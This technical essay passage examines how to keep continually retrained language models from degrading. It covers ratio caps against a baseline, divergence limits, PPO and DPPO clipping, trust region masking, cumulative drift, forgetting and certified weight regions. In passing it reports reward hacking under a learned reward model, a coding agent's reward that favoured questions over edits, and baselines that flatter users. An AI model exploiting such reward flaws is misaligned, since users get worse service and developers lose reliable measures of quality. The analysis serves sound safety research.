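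High counts also don't make the reward correct. Composer's clarifying questions would probably have passed any threshold, so the threshold would not have stopped training from favouring them.

### Capping each response by its ratio to the baseline

A language model can compute the probability of any response it might give, even to a prompt nobody has sent before. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to limit how much more likely a response may become than it was under a safe policy. For a cap c, they take the smaller of two numbers for each response and rescale the results to add up to 1:

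capped policy ∝ min(candidate, c × baseline)

An invented example with c = 2:

| Response | Baseline | Candidate | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.610 |
| Ask a question | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.366 |
| Delete a file | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.024 |

The candidate would delete files twenty times as often as the baseline. The cap reduces the probability of deletion to 0.02, and rescaling raises it to 0.024. The capped policy matches the baseline when c is very small and the candidate when c is very large. To serve the capped policy, the system draws a response from one of the two models, compares its probability under both, and sometimes rejects it and draws again. This takes computing time but requires no retraining.

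The developer chooses an acceptable average loss α, and the method finds the cap. It starts with a small c and raises it gradually. At each step it estimates the loss of the capped policy from old logs, giving more weight to responses that this policy would produce more often. It also adds one imaginary record with the worst possible loss, B. The search stops before the estimate exceeds α. If all records had equal weight and B were 1, 999 records with five harmful answers would give an estimate of (5 + 1)/1,000 = 0.6%. Certifying a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 records with no harmful answers.

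A developer who tested many caps and picked the boldest one that looked safe would tend to pick one whose risk the data happened to understate. Prinster and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring every smaller cap to pass as well, and their guarantee accounts for what remains:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

The number ε measures the relative amount by which the chosen cap would change if one record were replaced by another. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.069.

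The guarantee requires a starting policy whose true loss is already at most α, and a known upper limit on the loss. Any response that is possible under one policy must be possible under the others, and the mix of requests must stay the same. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the working version, which approximates the proof's exact weights because they take too much computation. The loss is also an average over all users, so a small group could fare much worse.

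Somebody also has to label the losses. If nobody noticed a fault in the baseline's old answers, the method counts it as harmless and may let the candidate repeat it more often.

None of the experiments involved live users. The closest one used a small, 14-million-parameter language model to design sequences for an artificial problem modelled on biology. Without a limit on rule-breaking, over 80% of the model's proposals soon broke the problem's rules. The method kept the rate near the chosen limit, and moderate limits even improved the results slightly, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But those moderate limits still allowed more than 60% of proposals to break the rules, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn with a limit of one harmful answer in 10,000.

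### When the baseline no longer fits

A baseline's weights stay fixed while its users change. Theocharous and colleagues point out that trends and seasons constantly change how customers behave, and Prinster and colleagues accept that their cap may need recalibrating when requests change.

A baseline's old score can make a new candidate look worse or better than it is. Suppose the baseline scored 0.40 last spring. If a popular programming library has changed since then, the baseline might score 0.34 today, and a candidate that scores 0.36 would look like a step back even though it is an improvement. If requests have become easier, the baseline might score 0.46 today, and a candidate that scores 0.42 would look like progress even though it would serve users worse than the baseline.

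A service can address this by keeping the baseline running for a small random share of users and comparing both versions over the same hours. For Tab, 1% of traffic is 4 million requests a day, enough to measure an acceptance rate near 40% with a standard error of about 0.0002. At the same 1% share, the baseline of a service with 10,000 requests a day would handle only 100, giving a standard error of 0.05. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take more than three weeks, and by then the service's users may have changed again.

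Re-measuring doesn't help when the baseline has no record of an action. For example, when a developer first adds a tool for sending emails, the baseline has never sent one. Baseline bootstrapping would keep the probability of sending at zero, and so would the ratio cap, because any multiple of zero is zero. The developer has to choose a new starting point for that tool, such as drafting emails for the user to send. Microsoft advised returning to apprentice mode after major changes to the input data, but that mode works only if an existing system already makes the new decisions.

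New groups of users are easier to overlook. If 100 of the 10,000 sessions in a record come from one group, the margin of error for that group is about ten times as wide as for the whole record, so a serious problem affecting the group could go undetected.

The baseline also passes on its own faults. If the model was already flattering users when it was copied, the copy will flatter them too, and any content that malicious voters had planted by then stays in the weights. All these methods aim to keep the new policy from being much worse than the old one, or from exceeding a loss that the old one already meets, and none of them requires the old policy to be good.

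### Refreshing the baseline or keeping it fixed

A developer can deal with an ageing baseline by replacing it with each new version. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) study how to schedule such updates. They set the schedule in advance to maximise average performance while limiting the expected number of updates that make the policy worse. If each of 50 updates has a 2% chance of making it worse, that expected number is one. Their analysis supports updating often when improvements are large compared with the noise, and waiting longer otherwise.

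But they assume that the population stays the same, and that the deployed policy doesn't affect the data used to train later ones. A live loop breaks the second assumption by design. The budget also counts harmful updates without measuring their size. If each version only has to match its predecessor, a series of small declines can pass unnoticed, so some developers also penalise distance from a fixed baseline.

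Comparing the model with a fixed baseline shows the total decline, but the baseline becomes outdated, and users lose more from a return to it as they come to rely on newer abilities. A fixed baseline can also hold back good changes, because a cap on the ratio to last year's model blocks new solutions as readily as new faults.

Developers can continue training from the incumbent while a fixed baseline serves a small share of users, as a point of comparison and a fallback. They can occasionally replace that baseline with a newer version once the newer one has built up its own record, including the evidence that takes weeks to arrive. They should keep the old baseline's results too, to measure the total change since the beginning. In a loop like Composer's, each version serves for only about five hours, so none will build up such a record unless the developer keeps one running for weeks.

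## Limiting how far one update can move the model

A candidate model has no track record, but if developers can show that it gives almost the same answers as the incumbent, most of what they know about the incumbent also applies to the candidate. To do this, they need a measure of how much the answers differ that they can relate to user harm, and a way to keep that difference within a set limit during training.

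### Why small changes to the weights are not enough

Developers can limit the change in the weights directly. The learning rate scales every gradient step, so a lower rate means smaller steps. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. Training only a small adapter limits how many weights can change. These limits add almost no overhead, but a developer can't tell from them how much the answers will change.

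A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a token's score is the sum of 4,096 inputs, each +1 or −1, multiplied by their weights. If training moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that matches its input's sign, the score rises by about 4.1. With the other scores unchanged, that multiplies the token's odds by 60 and raises its probability from 1% to 38%. If the same 4,096 changes had random signs, they would typically shift the score by 0.06, and the probability would stay near 1%. Both updates have the same length, so a limit on length would allow both or block both. Training tends to produce updates like the first, because the gradient is the direction in which the reward rises fastest.

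Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, can magnify tiny differences further. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen, and that a token's probability can then drop from 0.9 to about 0.001. This can happen when the same weights run on different software.

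There is also experimental evidence that a low learning rate gives too little protection. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the very low rates usually used to train language models, around one millionth, make other limits unnecessary. The team trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so stable training should have ended near 100% accuracy. Methods with no limit on the change in behaviour improved for a while and then collapsed, even at these low rates.

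### The most that one update can cost

A limit on behaviour leads to a simple limit on harm. Let p(y) be the incumbent's probability of giving response y, q(y) the candidate's, and R(y) the reward, between 0 and 1. The change in expected reward is

J(q) − J(p) = Σ [q(y) − p(y)] R(y)

The fall is largest if every response that became less likely was worth 1 and every response that became more likely is worth 0. It then equals the probability that moved from the first group to the second, which is the total variation distance (TV). So

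|J(q) − J(p)| ≤ TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL/2)

The second step is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that works with the KL divergence in either direction, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. In the earlier example of a bug fix, the two versions had a TV of 0.20 and a KL divergence of 0.085. The TV limits the possible fall in reward to at most 20 points out of 100, and the KL divergence alone gives a similar limit of 20.6 points. The reward actually rose by 7 points.

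A KL divergence of 0.01 allows a fall of √0.005, or about 7 points. This has to be the divergence of the whole response. The KL chain rule says that it equals the sum of the average divergences at each token, so long responses use up the allowance quickly:

| Tokens in response | Average KL per token | KL of whole response | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 3 points |
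| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 7 points |
| 4,096 | 0.0001 | 0.41 | 45 points |
| 20,000 | 0.0001 | 2 | 100 points |

To keep the possible fall to one point over 4,096 tokens, the average would have to stay below 0.00000005 per token.

Before any user receives the candidate, a developer can estimate the divergence by running the candidate over the incumbent's logged responses and computing the probability it gives each token. If the logs also include the incumbent's full probability distribution at each token, the calculation at each token is exact. Only the model's own tokens contribute to the sum, because tool outputs and users' replies are equally likely under both versions given the same conversation so far.

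The limit holds for any reward between 0 and 1, including users' real satisfaction, which nobody has measured, so a flaw in the reward signal can't invalidate it. This makes it especially useful in a live loop, where the reward signal is often what fails. It depends on the mix of requests staying the same and on harm from one session not carrying over into the next. It also caps only the drop from the incumbent model, which may already be worse than the baseline.

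The limit assumes the worst case, in which an update shifts probability only from the best responses to the worst, and few updates do that. It also applies to gains. An update that raises the expected reward by 7 points must have a total variation distance of at least 0.07, so a developer who uses the limit to rule out any fall of more than one point also rules out any gain of more than one point. With four updates a day, these small gains may still add up fast enough, but small falls can add up too.

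### Why an improvement is harder to promise

Even with a limit on how much worse one update can make the model, every update could still make it worse. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to guarantee that an update improves the model.

The difficulty is that the logs come from the incumbent. Suppose a coding agent can either patch a file, which always earns 0.5, or rewrite it. After a rewrite, it earns 1 if it runs the tests and 0 if it skips them. The figures are invented:

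| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rewrite | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of running the tests after a rewrite | 90% | 30% |
| Expected reward | 0.54 | 0.32 |

An estimate from the incumbent's logs would put the candidate at 0.80. Rewrites look excellent in those logs because the incumbent nearly always tests them. The candidate neglects testing, which lowers its score by 0.6 per rewrite. Only 10% of the logged sessions contain a rewrite, so the estimate subtracts an average of 0.06 per session. When the candidate is deployed, 90% of sessions contain one, and the actual reduction is 0.54.

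The performance difference identity of Kakade and Langford (2002) makes this exact. The advantage A of an action is how much better it turns out, on average, than the incumbent's usual behaviour in the same situation. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, write the identity as

J(new) = J(old) + E_new[Σ γᵗ A_old(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action and γ is the discount for delay, as in baseline bootstrapping. The average is over the situations that the new policy reaches. Those can't be observed during training, so Schulman and colleagues use the situations in the old policy's logs instead and call the resulting estimate L. It is accurate for very small policy changes but can be badly wrong for large ones, as with the coding agent.

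Kakade and Langford bounded the error for a policy that mixes a small share of new behaviour into the old at every step. Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any change of policy:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − 4εγ/(1 − γ)² × α²

In this trust-region bound, α is the largest total variation distance (TV) between the two policies in any situation, and ε is the largest advantage in absolute value. For a small step in a good direction, halving α halves the predicted gain but quarters the penalty, so a small enough step is sure to improve the policy.

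With γ = 0.99, even an update that shifted all its probability in the best possible direction would be small enough only if α were below about 0.005, meaning the model could move no more than half a percentage point of probability in any situation. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that steps based on the theory would be very small, so their practical method drops the penalty and caps the KL divergence at a chosen value. It caps the average over situations instead of the maximum, because computing with a separate limit for every situation would be impractical. They call this a heuristic. In simulated walking and Atari games, it usually led to steady improvement.

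Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, later supplied some theory for the average. If the average KL divergence is at most δ, and the optimiser solves the capped problem exactly, one update can lower the expected reward by at most

√(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is now the largest average advantage of the new policy in any situation. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, a task where only the next few steps matter, this is 0.28ε. For γ = 0.99 it is 1,400ε, so for long tasks the result explains why the method is reasonable without giving a usable number.

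### The bound at the length of a real answer

Language models usually train without discounting, so γ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Qi and colleagues derive a version that uses the number of tokens T instead. For a reward between 0 and 1, it reads

J(new) − J(old) ≥ predicted gain − 2T(T − 1)α²

The penalty in the classical bound grows with the square of the response's length because changing any token alters the text that precedes every later token. Li and colleagues calculate the bound for a response of 4,096 tokens where no token's KL divergence exceeds 0.0001. It allows an error of up to 1,677, even though the reward can't change by more than 1.

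They then derive tighter bounds. One takes the square root of the summed KL divergences of the earlier tokens, which grows more slowly than the sum of their total variation distances. Another, the mixed bound, also uses the measured divergence of the whole response. The last column shows how small the divergences must be, by the same formulas, for the possible error to drop below 1. In rows with two divergences, both shrink by the same factor.

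| Bound | Assumed divergence | Possible error | Needed for an error below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Token KL at most 0.0001 | 1,677 | Token KL below 0.00000006 |
| Square root of summed KL | Token KL at most 0.0001 | 35 | Token KL below 0.000003 |
| Mixed, using KL | The same, and response KL of 0.01 | 8.2 | Token KL below 0.000012 and response KL below 0.0012 |
| Mixed, using TV | Token TV at most 0.005, response TV of 0.05 | 4.1 | Token TV below 0.0025 and response TV below 0.025 |

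Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long responses. That is true for small enough divergences, but a guarantee that allows an error of 4.1 is still vacuous when the scale only runs from 0 to 1.

An error just below 1 wouldn't help much either, because the predicted gain must exceed the error. Suppose the gain predicted from the logs is one point, and the developer knows only the maximum token divergence. The developer can then use the second bound in the table to certify an improvement only if that maximum is below about 0.00000003, which keeps the divergence of a whole 4,096-token response to at most 0.00012. By the simple limit, any update that small can change the reward by at most 0.8 points in either direction, which is less than the predicted gain.

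Qi and colleagues also give a lower bound on the actual gain that uses the average divergence. It subtracts a penalty of 4D from the predicted gain, where D is the sum of the token-level TV distances along an average response, so the penalty grows only in proportion to response length. But the predicted gain can never exceed 2D, so this bound can never guarantee an improvement.

In the last row of the table, a response TV of 0.05 means that users can lose at most 5 points under the simple limit, while the promise of improvement has a margin of error of 410 points. For a live loop, the cap on losses is the useful part of this theory. The promise of improvement has mostly served, and still serves, as a motivation for training methods. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and the paper on group adaptive clipping both start from the same bound on the maximum. The latter then replaces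 the maximum with an average over the batch to make the problem tractable.

### Clipping the ratio

The standard method for language models is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and other colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO looks at each token in a logged response and computes the ratio r between its new and old probabilities. With A for the estimated advantage and c for the clip width, often 0.2, training maximises the sum over tokens of

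min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Raising a token's probability after a good response therefore improves the training objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2, and lowering it after a bad response does so only until the ratio reaches 0.8.

Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's ratio further outside the allowed range, but it isn't a hard limit. All tokens share the same weights, so changes aimed at other tokens can still move a clipped token's ratio further out. In the first gradient step on fresh data, every ratio is 1 apart from numerical differences, so clipping has almost no effect, however large the step. A loop that takes only one step on each fresh batch would get little protection from it.

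Qi and colleagues identify a more basic flaw, which a pair of examples makes clear:

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

PPO clips the rare token's rise because its ratio is far above 1.2. It allows the common token's fall because 0.81 is still inside the range, even though the fall moves 19 times as much probability. By the simple limit, the fall could lower the reward by 19 points, compared with one point for the rise. Qi and colleagues found that PPO often clipped numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which a model needs to work through a problem. Relaxing the clipping for unlikely tokens made training faster.

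The argument is convincing for average reward and stable training, but less so for safety. If the rare token begins a command that deletes a user's files, the update has made deletion a hundred times as common. This increase is obvious from the ratio but looks negligible when measured by the amount of probability moved. The cap on ratios to a trusted baseline, described in the previous section, protects against this kind of change. A developer who replaces ratio clipping to speed up learning may need a separate check on rare, dangerous actions.

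### Limiting the divergence itself

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which replaces the ratio with an estimate of how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved from the old policy's. DPPO drops a sampled token from the gradient only when that distance is above a threshold and training would push the token's probability further from its old value.

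Storing the probability of every possible token would take too much memory, so the simplest version of DPPO tracks only the sampled token and treats all the others as one group. It estimates the TV as the difference between the sampled token's old and new probabilities, here 0.0099 for the rare token and 0.19 for the common one. A fuller version also tracks the 20 most likely tokens. Both versions can underestimate the true distance but never overestimate it, and they performed about equally well in training.

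The threshold determines whether the common token's probability can fall further. Qi and colleagues used a TV threshold of 0.15 in their stability tests, which would block a further fall, and 0.2 in most of their larger experiments, which would allow it. Their KL version, with a threshold of 0.05, would block the fall because the KL divergence in this case is about 0.18.

In the test with 1,460 solvable problems, DPPO stayed stable and came close to a perfect score. To find which changes had caused the other methods to collapse, the team blocked only those in which training on a bad response had already lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more. This stabilised the training, although such changes made up at most 0.5% of the total. With a looser threshold of 0.8, training eventually collapsed again. Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalising a token to which the model gives a high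 probability may damage what it has already learned. In a live loop, negative rewards come from rejections and complaints, so how the system handles them is especially important.

Developers often generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two can give different probabilities for identical weights. Many open-source systems recompute the old model's probabilities in the training program and measure the change from those. Qi and colleagues also found that training collapsed when they did this, even with DPPO, and was stable only when they used the probabilities from the program that had generated the responses. To do the same in a live loop, developers would have to log the probabilities on the servers that answer users.

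The larger experiments used five setups with models of 8 or 30 billion parameters and about 13,000 maths problems. DPPO learned faster than PPO-style clipping and reached higher scores in all five. It never collapsed, while the clipped version collapsed in one setup. The problems have checkable answers, so the results show how well DPPO controls the optimiser when the reward is sound.

Another experiment used a reward model trained on human preferences. The reward under DPPO rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, an outside test of response quality, were lower at the later checkpoints. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, which can happen even when each step is limited, and they report the result from step 150.

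### Dropping whole responses

Li and colleagues argue that limits on single tokens aren't enough, because an unreliable token affects the estimate for everything that follows it. They also show how PPO's clipping can backfire. If a token in a bad response has become much more likely, PPO doesn't clip its ratio, so that training can make the token less likely again. But if the ratio is high because of a rounding difference, the model gets a huge correction for a change it never learned.

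Their alternative, Trust Region Masking, works as follows:

1. The serving program stores the probabilities of all possible tokens while it generates a response.
2. Before each gradient step, the training program computes its own probabilities for the same text and the exact KL divergence at every token.
3. If any token exceeds the threshold, the whole response contributes nothing to the gradient.

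A variant of masking sets the threshold on the average over the response instead of the maximum, and developers can combine the two. In maths training with an 8-billion-parameter model, PPO's clipping made the instability worse. Masking kept training stable with a threshold of either 0.05 on the maximum or 0.001 on the average. Looser thresholds of 0.1 and 0.002 each failed alone, but combining them kept training stable.

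Even the stricter of these thresholds are far outside the range where the theory gives a guarantee. A maximum of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the worked example, and at that maximum the second bound in the table allows an error of about 2,600. An average of 0.001 adds up to 4.1 over 4,096 tokens, and the simple limit already allows a total loss once the sum reaches 2. The case for these thresholds is that they worked in the experiments.

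Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking does not restore their guarantee when its main requirement fails. Their proof requires every token the model could reach to stay within the threshold, in which case masking has nothing to remove. If some tokens exceed the threshold, masking removes the rejected responses from the gradient, but the two policies are still as far apart as before and the guarantee no longer applies. They therefore treat the share of accepted responses as a diagnostic and recommend keeping it above 70%. That standard is lenient, because a single rejected response shows that the requirement fails. Another of their bounds doesn't need the requirement, but it subtracts the share of rejected responses from the guaranteed gain, so 70% acceptance alone lowers that gain by 30 points.

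Masking also discards long responses more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold at random, masking keeps 99% of responses with 100 tokens, 66% of those with 4,096 and 14% of those with 20,000. A coding agent would therefore learn mostly from its short tasks. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length but give a weaker guarantee.

PPO, DPPO and masking all work by leaving some terms out of the gradient. None of them checks the model after the last step, so the developer still has to compare the finished candidate with the model it would replace. That comparison is usually summarised as an average.

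### Rare inputs and the average

Suppose 0.1% of requests ask an agent to clean up a database. The incumbent asks for confirmation in 99% of these cases and the candidate in 1%. Everything else stays the same, including what each version writes once it has decided whether to ask. For these requests, the behaviour has almost completely reversed, with a TV of 0.98 and a KL divergence of 4.5. Averaged over all requests, the TV is 0.001 and the KL divergence is 0.0045, so the candidate would pass a limit of 0.01 on the average KL divergence.

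The simple limit still holds. The average reward can fall by at most 0.1 points, because 99.9% of requests are unaffected. But for a user with a database to clean up, the reward could fall by 98 points. Li and colleagues prove that no formula can recover the maximum KL divergence from the average. In their example, one situation has a KL divergence of 1 and occurs with probability p, while nothing else changes. The average is then p, and the maximum is 1 however small p is.

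Schulman and colleagues (2015) simplified their method by limiting the average change in the model's behavior across situations instead of the maximum. An average limit can still allow a large change in a rare situation. They reported that the two limits performed about equally well, but they measured total reward, which a rare situation hardly affects.

Developers can't compute the true maximum divergence for a language model, because they can't list every possible prompt. But they can set a separate limit for each type of request they worry about. For each type, they could keep a few hundred prompts with the incumbent's answers and measure the divergence on those alone, where a value of 4.5 would be unmistakable.

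To check types of request that nobody has listed, developers can sort a sample of logged responses by their largest token divergence and read the ones at the top. The sample has to be large to include rare requests. If one request in 1,000 asks the model to clean up a database, a random sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 10,000 has a chance below 0.01%. If the rate were one in a million, a sample of 10,000 would miss them 99% of the time.

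## How small updates add up

The limits in the previous section apply to each update separately, so a model can stay within them at every release and still end up far from where it started.

### A hundred small steps

Total variation distance (TV) obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first version of a model to the last is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions. If a developer allows a distance of 0.01 per update, 100 updates can add up to a distance of 1, which means the first and last versions have no possible responses in common. At one update every five hours, 100 updates take about three weeks.

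Suppose a coding agent starts out editing the code in every session, and each update moves one percentage point of probability from editing to asking a question. No update exceeds the limit, yet after 100 updates the agent only asks questions. Losses can add up the same way. Under the simple limit, an update with a TV of 0.01 can lower users' reward by at most one point out of 100, so 100 such updates can lower it by all 100 points.

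That worst case requires every update to go in the same direction. If each update moved the share of questions up or down by one point at random, the net change after 100 updates would typically be about 10 points, because it grows with the square root of the number of updates. Noise in training behaves roughly like this. A flaw in the reward is worse because it pushes every update the same way, as Composer's reward did when it favoured questions over risky edits.

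KL divergence can hide this growth because it does not obey the triangle inequality. When a model takes small steps in one direction, its divergence from the starting version grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the share of sessions in which the agent asks a question rises from 50% to 90% over 40 updates of one point each. The 40 divergences between neighbouring versions add up to 0.011, but the divergence between the last version and the first is 0.37. A developer who adds up the logged divergences would underestimate the drift by a factor of more than thirty, so the developer also needs to measure the divergence from the first version directly.

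### Losses that pass every test

Tests that compare each candidate only with the incumbent have the same weakness. They have to allow some drop in score, because a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent will score lower about half the time by chance. But if a test allows a drop of 0.5 points each time, 20 releases can lower the score by 10 points. With a release every five hours, that would take just over four days.

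A larger test makes each comparison more precise, but catching a slow decline this way takes many sessions. With an acceptance rate near 40%, a fall of 0.5 points reaches two standard errors only after about 77,000 sessions with each version, while a fall of 10 points needs about 200. A slow decline is therefore far easier to detect by comparing the newest version with a fixed baseline than by comparing consecutive versions.

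The developer can then set one tolerance for the whole series. If no version may score more than one point below the baseline, the total fall is limited to one point, plus measurement error, however many releases there are. This works only if the baseline keeps receiving its small share of live traffic.

### Tying the model to a fixed baseline

A cap on the model's distance from the baseline also limits how far its average reward can fall, however many updates it goes through. If the total variation distance between them never exceeds 0.05, the model's average reward can't fall more than five points below the baseline's.

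Developers more often use a penalty. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(model ‖ baseline)

where a larger β holds the model closer. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, a study of what language models forget in training, use a known solution to this problem. If training fully optimises the objective, each response y ends up with a probability proportional to

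baseline(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

This formula does not depend on the number of updates. Suppose a bad response wrongly earns a reward of 1 while every other response earns 0. With β = 10, the formula multiplies the bad response's odds by exp(0.1), or about 1.1. If its probability under the baseline was 1%, the penalty holds it at 1.1%.

If the developer instead measures the penalty from the incumbent, the reference changes with every release, and each update multiplies the odds of the bad response by about 1.1 again. After 100 updates, the odds are about 22,000 times higher, and the bad response has a probability of 99.6%. The two loops differ only in whether the reference model stays fixed.

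A fixed reference does not help if the penalty is too weak. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.05, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of exp(20), or 485 million. When they removed the penalty, the models learned and forgot about as much as before, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Those runs lasted only two passes through a dataset, so they are weak evidence about a loop that runs for months, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't count the penalty as a safeguard without checking that it has an effect.

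### What distance says about forgetting

Some losses don't show up in current traffic. If users spend the summer on web development, the model may get worse at database work, and nobody will complain until users return to it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Testing for it directly requires a list of everything the model used to do well, which for a language model is practically endless.

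In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a warning sign that needs no such list. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by reinforcement learning and some by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy given answers. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. When models performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their old skills than those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

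To find out why, they built a task small enough to train to the end many times. A three-layer network first learned to recognise clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It then trained on digits alone, while the team measured how much it forgot about clothing. The best predictor was KL(original ‖ trained), averaged over inputs from the new task. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for:

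| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ trained) | 0.96 |
| KL(trained ‖ original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight change, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The first measure reached 0.71 on the language models. Total variation gives the cleanest limit on losses in current traffic, but it was a weaker predictor of losses elsewhere.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the distance itself mattered or only the training method. In the digit task, they identified the correct answers closest to the original model and used them for supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. They argue that reinforcement learning tends to settle on a nearby solution because it picks among responses the model already gives, and they prove a version of this for yes-or-no rewards under simplifying conditions.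 But if the reward is faulty, the nearest solution that earns it may be a loophole. They also don't explain how a shift on one task damages performance on another.

Chen and colleagues confirm the main comparison on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. After supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, the larger Llama model scored 36 points lower on other tasks. After reinforcement learning, it had improved more on the puzzles and lost nothing on other tasks. Models also forgot little under supervised training when they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, so fully fresh data wasn't essential. A live loop whose data are a few hours old would probably keep much of this benefit.

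But they found a much weaker link between distance and forgetting. Across 18 runs with two small models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation was 0.52. When they compared two kinds of supervised training on each model and task, the run with the larger divergence showed less forgetting in four of the six pairs. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which adds noise.

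The 18 runs also cover tasks whose divergences differ greatly in scale. A Qwen model trained on general knowledge had a divergence of 3 and lost 14 points on other tasks, while a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning on arithmetic had a divergence of 71 and lost none. Within the instruction-following task, forgetting increased with divergence across all six runs. On the other two tasks, it did so only roughly. For every model and task, reinforcement learning produced the smallest divergence, and none of those runs lost more than 1.6 points.

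Together, the studies support using the divergence as a warning sign, with a separate threshold for each kind of work. If KL(baseline ‖ current model) on database requests rises well above its level in earlier, harmless versions, the developer has good reason to run the slower tests of old skills. A threshold copied from another task would tell the developer little, and a low divergence doesn't prove that the model has kept those skills. The measurement takes little extra compute, because the developer can run the current model over the answers that the baseline already gives to its small share of users.

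Neither study followed a model through hundreds of releases. Both mostly measured average scores, which could hide a drop in the score on either of the two safety tests that Chen and colleagues included.

### Replaying old work

The usual treatment for forgetting is replay, in which the developer keeps examples of earlier tasks in a buffer and mixes them into later training. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (*Provably Safe Model Updates*, 2025) tried buffers of 1,000, 5,000 and 15,000 examples with networks that learned handwritten digits two at a time. Replay helped a lot when the network had to tell all ten digits apart. It made no clear difference when the network was told which pair the digit came from, because that task was already easy. The largest buffer held about a quarter of the standard training set, a share that no service with hundreds of millions of requests a day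 could match.

In a live loop, old answers come from earlier versions of the model, so replaying them directly gives up the advantage of on-policy data. The developer can instead store the old requests, have the current model answer them again, and score the new answers. This requires a way to score them without the original user, such as running the code's tests. Replay also protects only what is in the buffer, and that protection can be narrow. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, safety examples improved test scores more than behaviour.

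### Certifying a region of weights

A penalty discourages drift and replay repairs some of it, but neither rules out a bad outcome. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) try to rule one out for a small class of problems. They compute a region of weights in which every model is safe on the original task and confine training to that region, so the guarantee holds for any number of updates.

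The method has three stages:

1. List every state of the original task in which at least one action is unsafe, and mark the safe actions. These are the safety-critical states.
2. Find a range for each weight, centred on its original value, such that the model prefers a safe action in every listed state wherever the weights lie within their ranges.
3. Train on the new task with any gradient method. After each step, move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

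The second stage uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose an action's score is 2 times one weight plus 3 times another. If each weight can change by up to 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.5. If a safe action scores 4 and an unsafe one 2.8, the safe action's score can't fall below 3.5 and the unsafe one's can't rise above 3.3, so the safe action scores higher throughout the region. The optimiser searches for the widest ranges that keep this true.

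SafeAdapt requires the combined probability of a state's k safe actions to exceed k/(k + 1). It computes these probabilities from the scores, with an adjustable amount of sharpening. With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. If this condition is met, at least one safe action has a probability above 1/3, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the most likely action is safe. To set a single threshold that works everywhere, the method uses the largest k in the list.

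Anisimov and colleagues tested this in grid worlds with networks of two small layers. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes, and the holes move between the first task and the second. The baselines were ordinary training and elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered on the first task. These are the results on a four-by-four grid, averaged over ten runs:

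| Training on the second task | Critical states still safe, first task | Episodes still safe, first task | Success, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A small drop in the second column can cause a large drop in the third, because one bad move on the usual route ruins the episode. On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt kept every critical state safe, compared with 49% for unrestricted training and 79% for the penalty. But its success on the second task fell to 88%.

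In the other test, an agent collects apples and has to avoid poisoned ones. With SafeAdapt, its reward on the original task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same drop as with unrestricted training. The agent stayed safe but became much less useful at that task, which the certificate allows.

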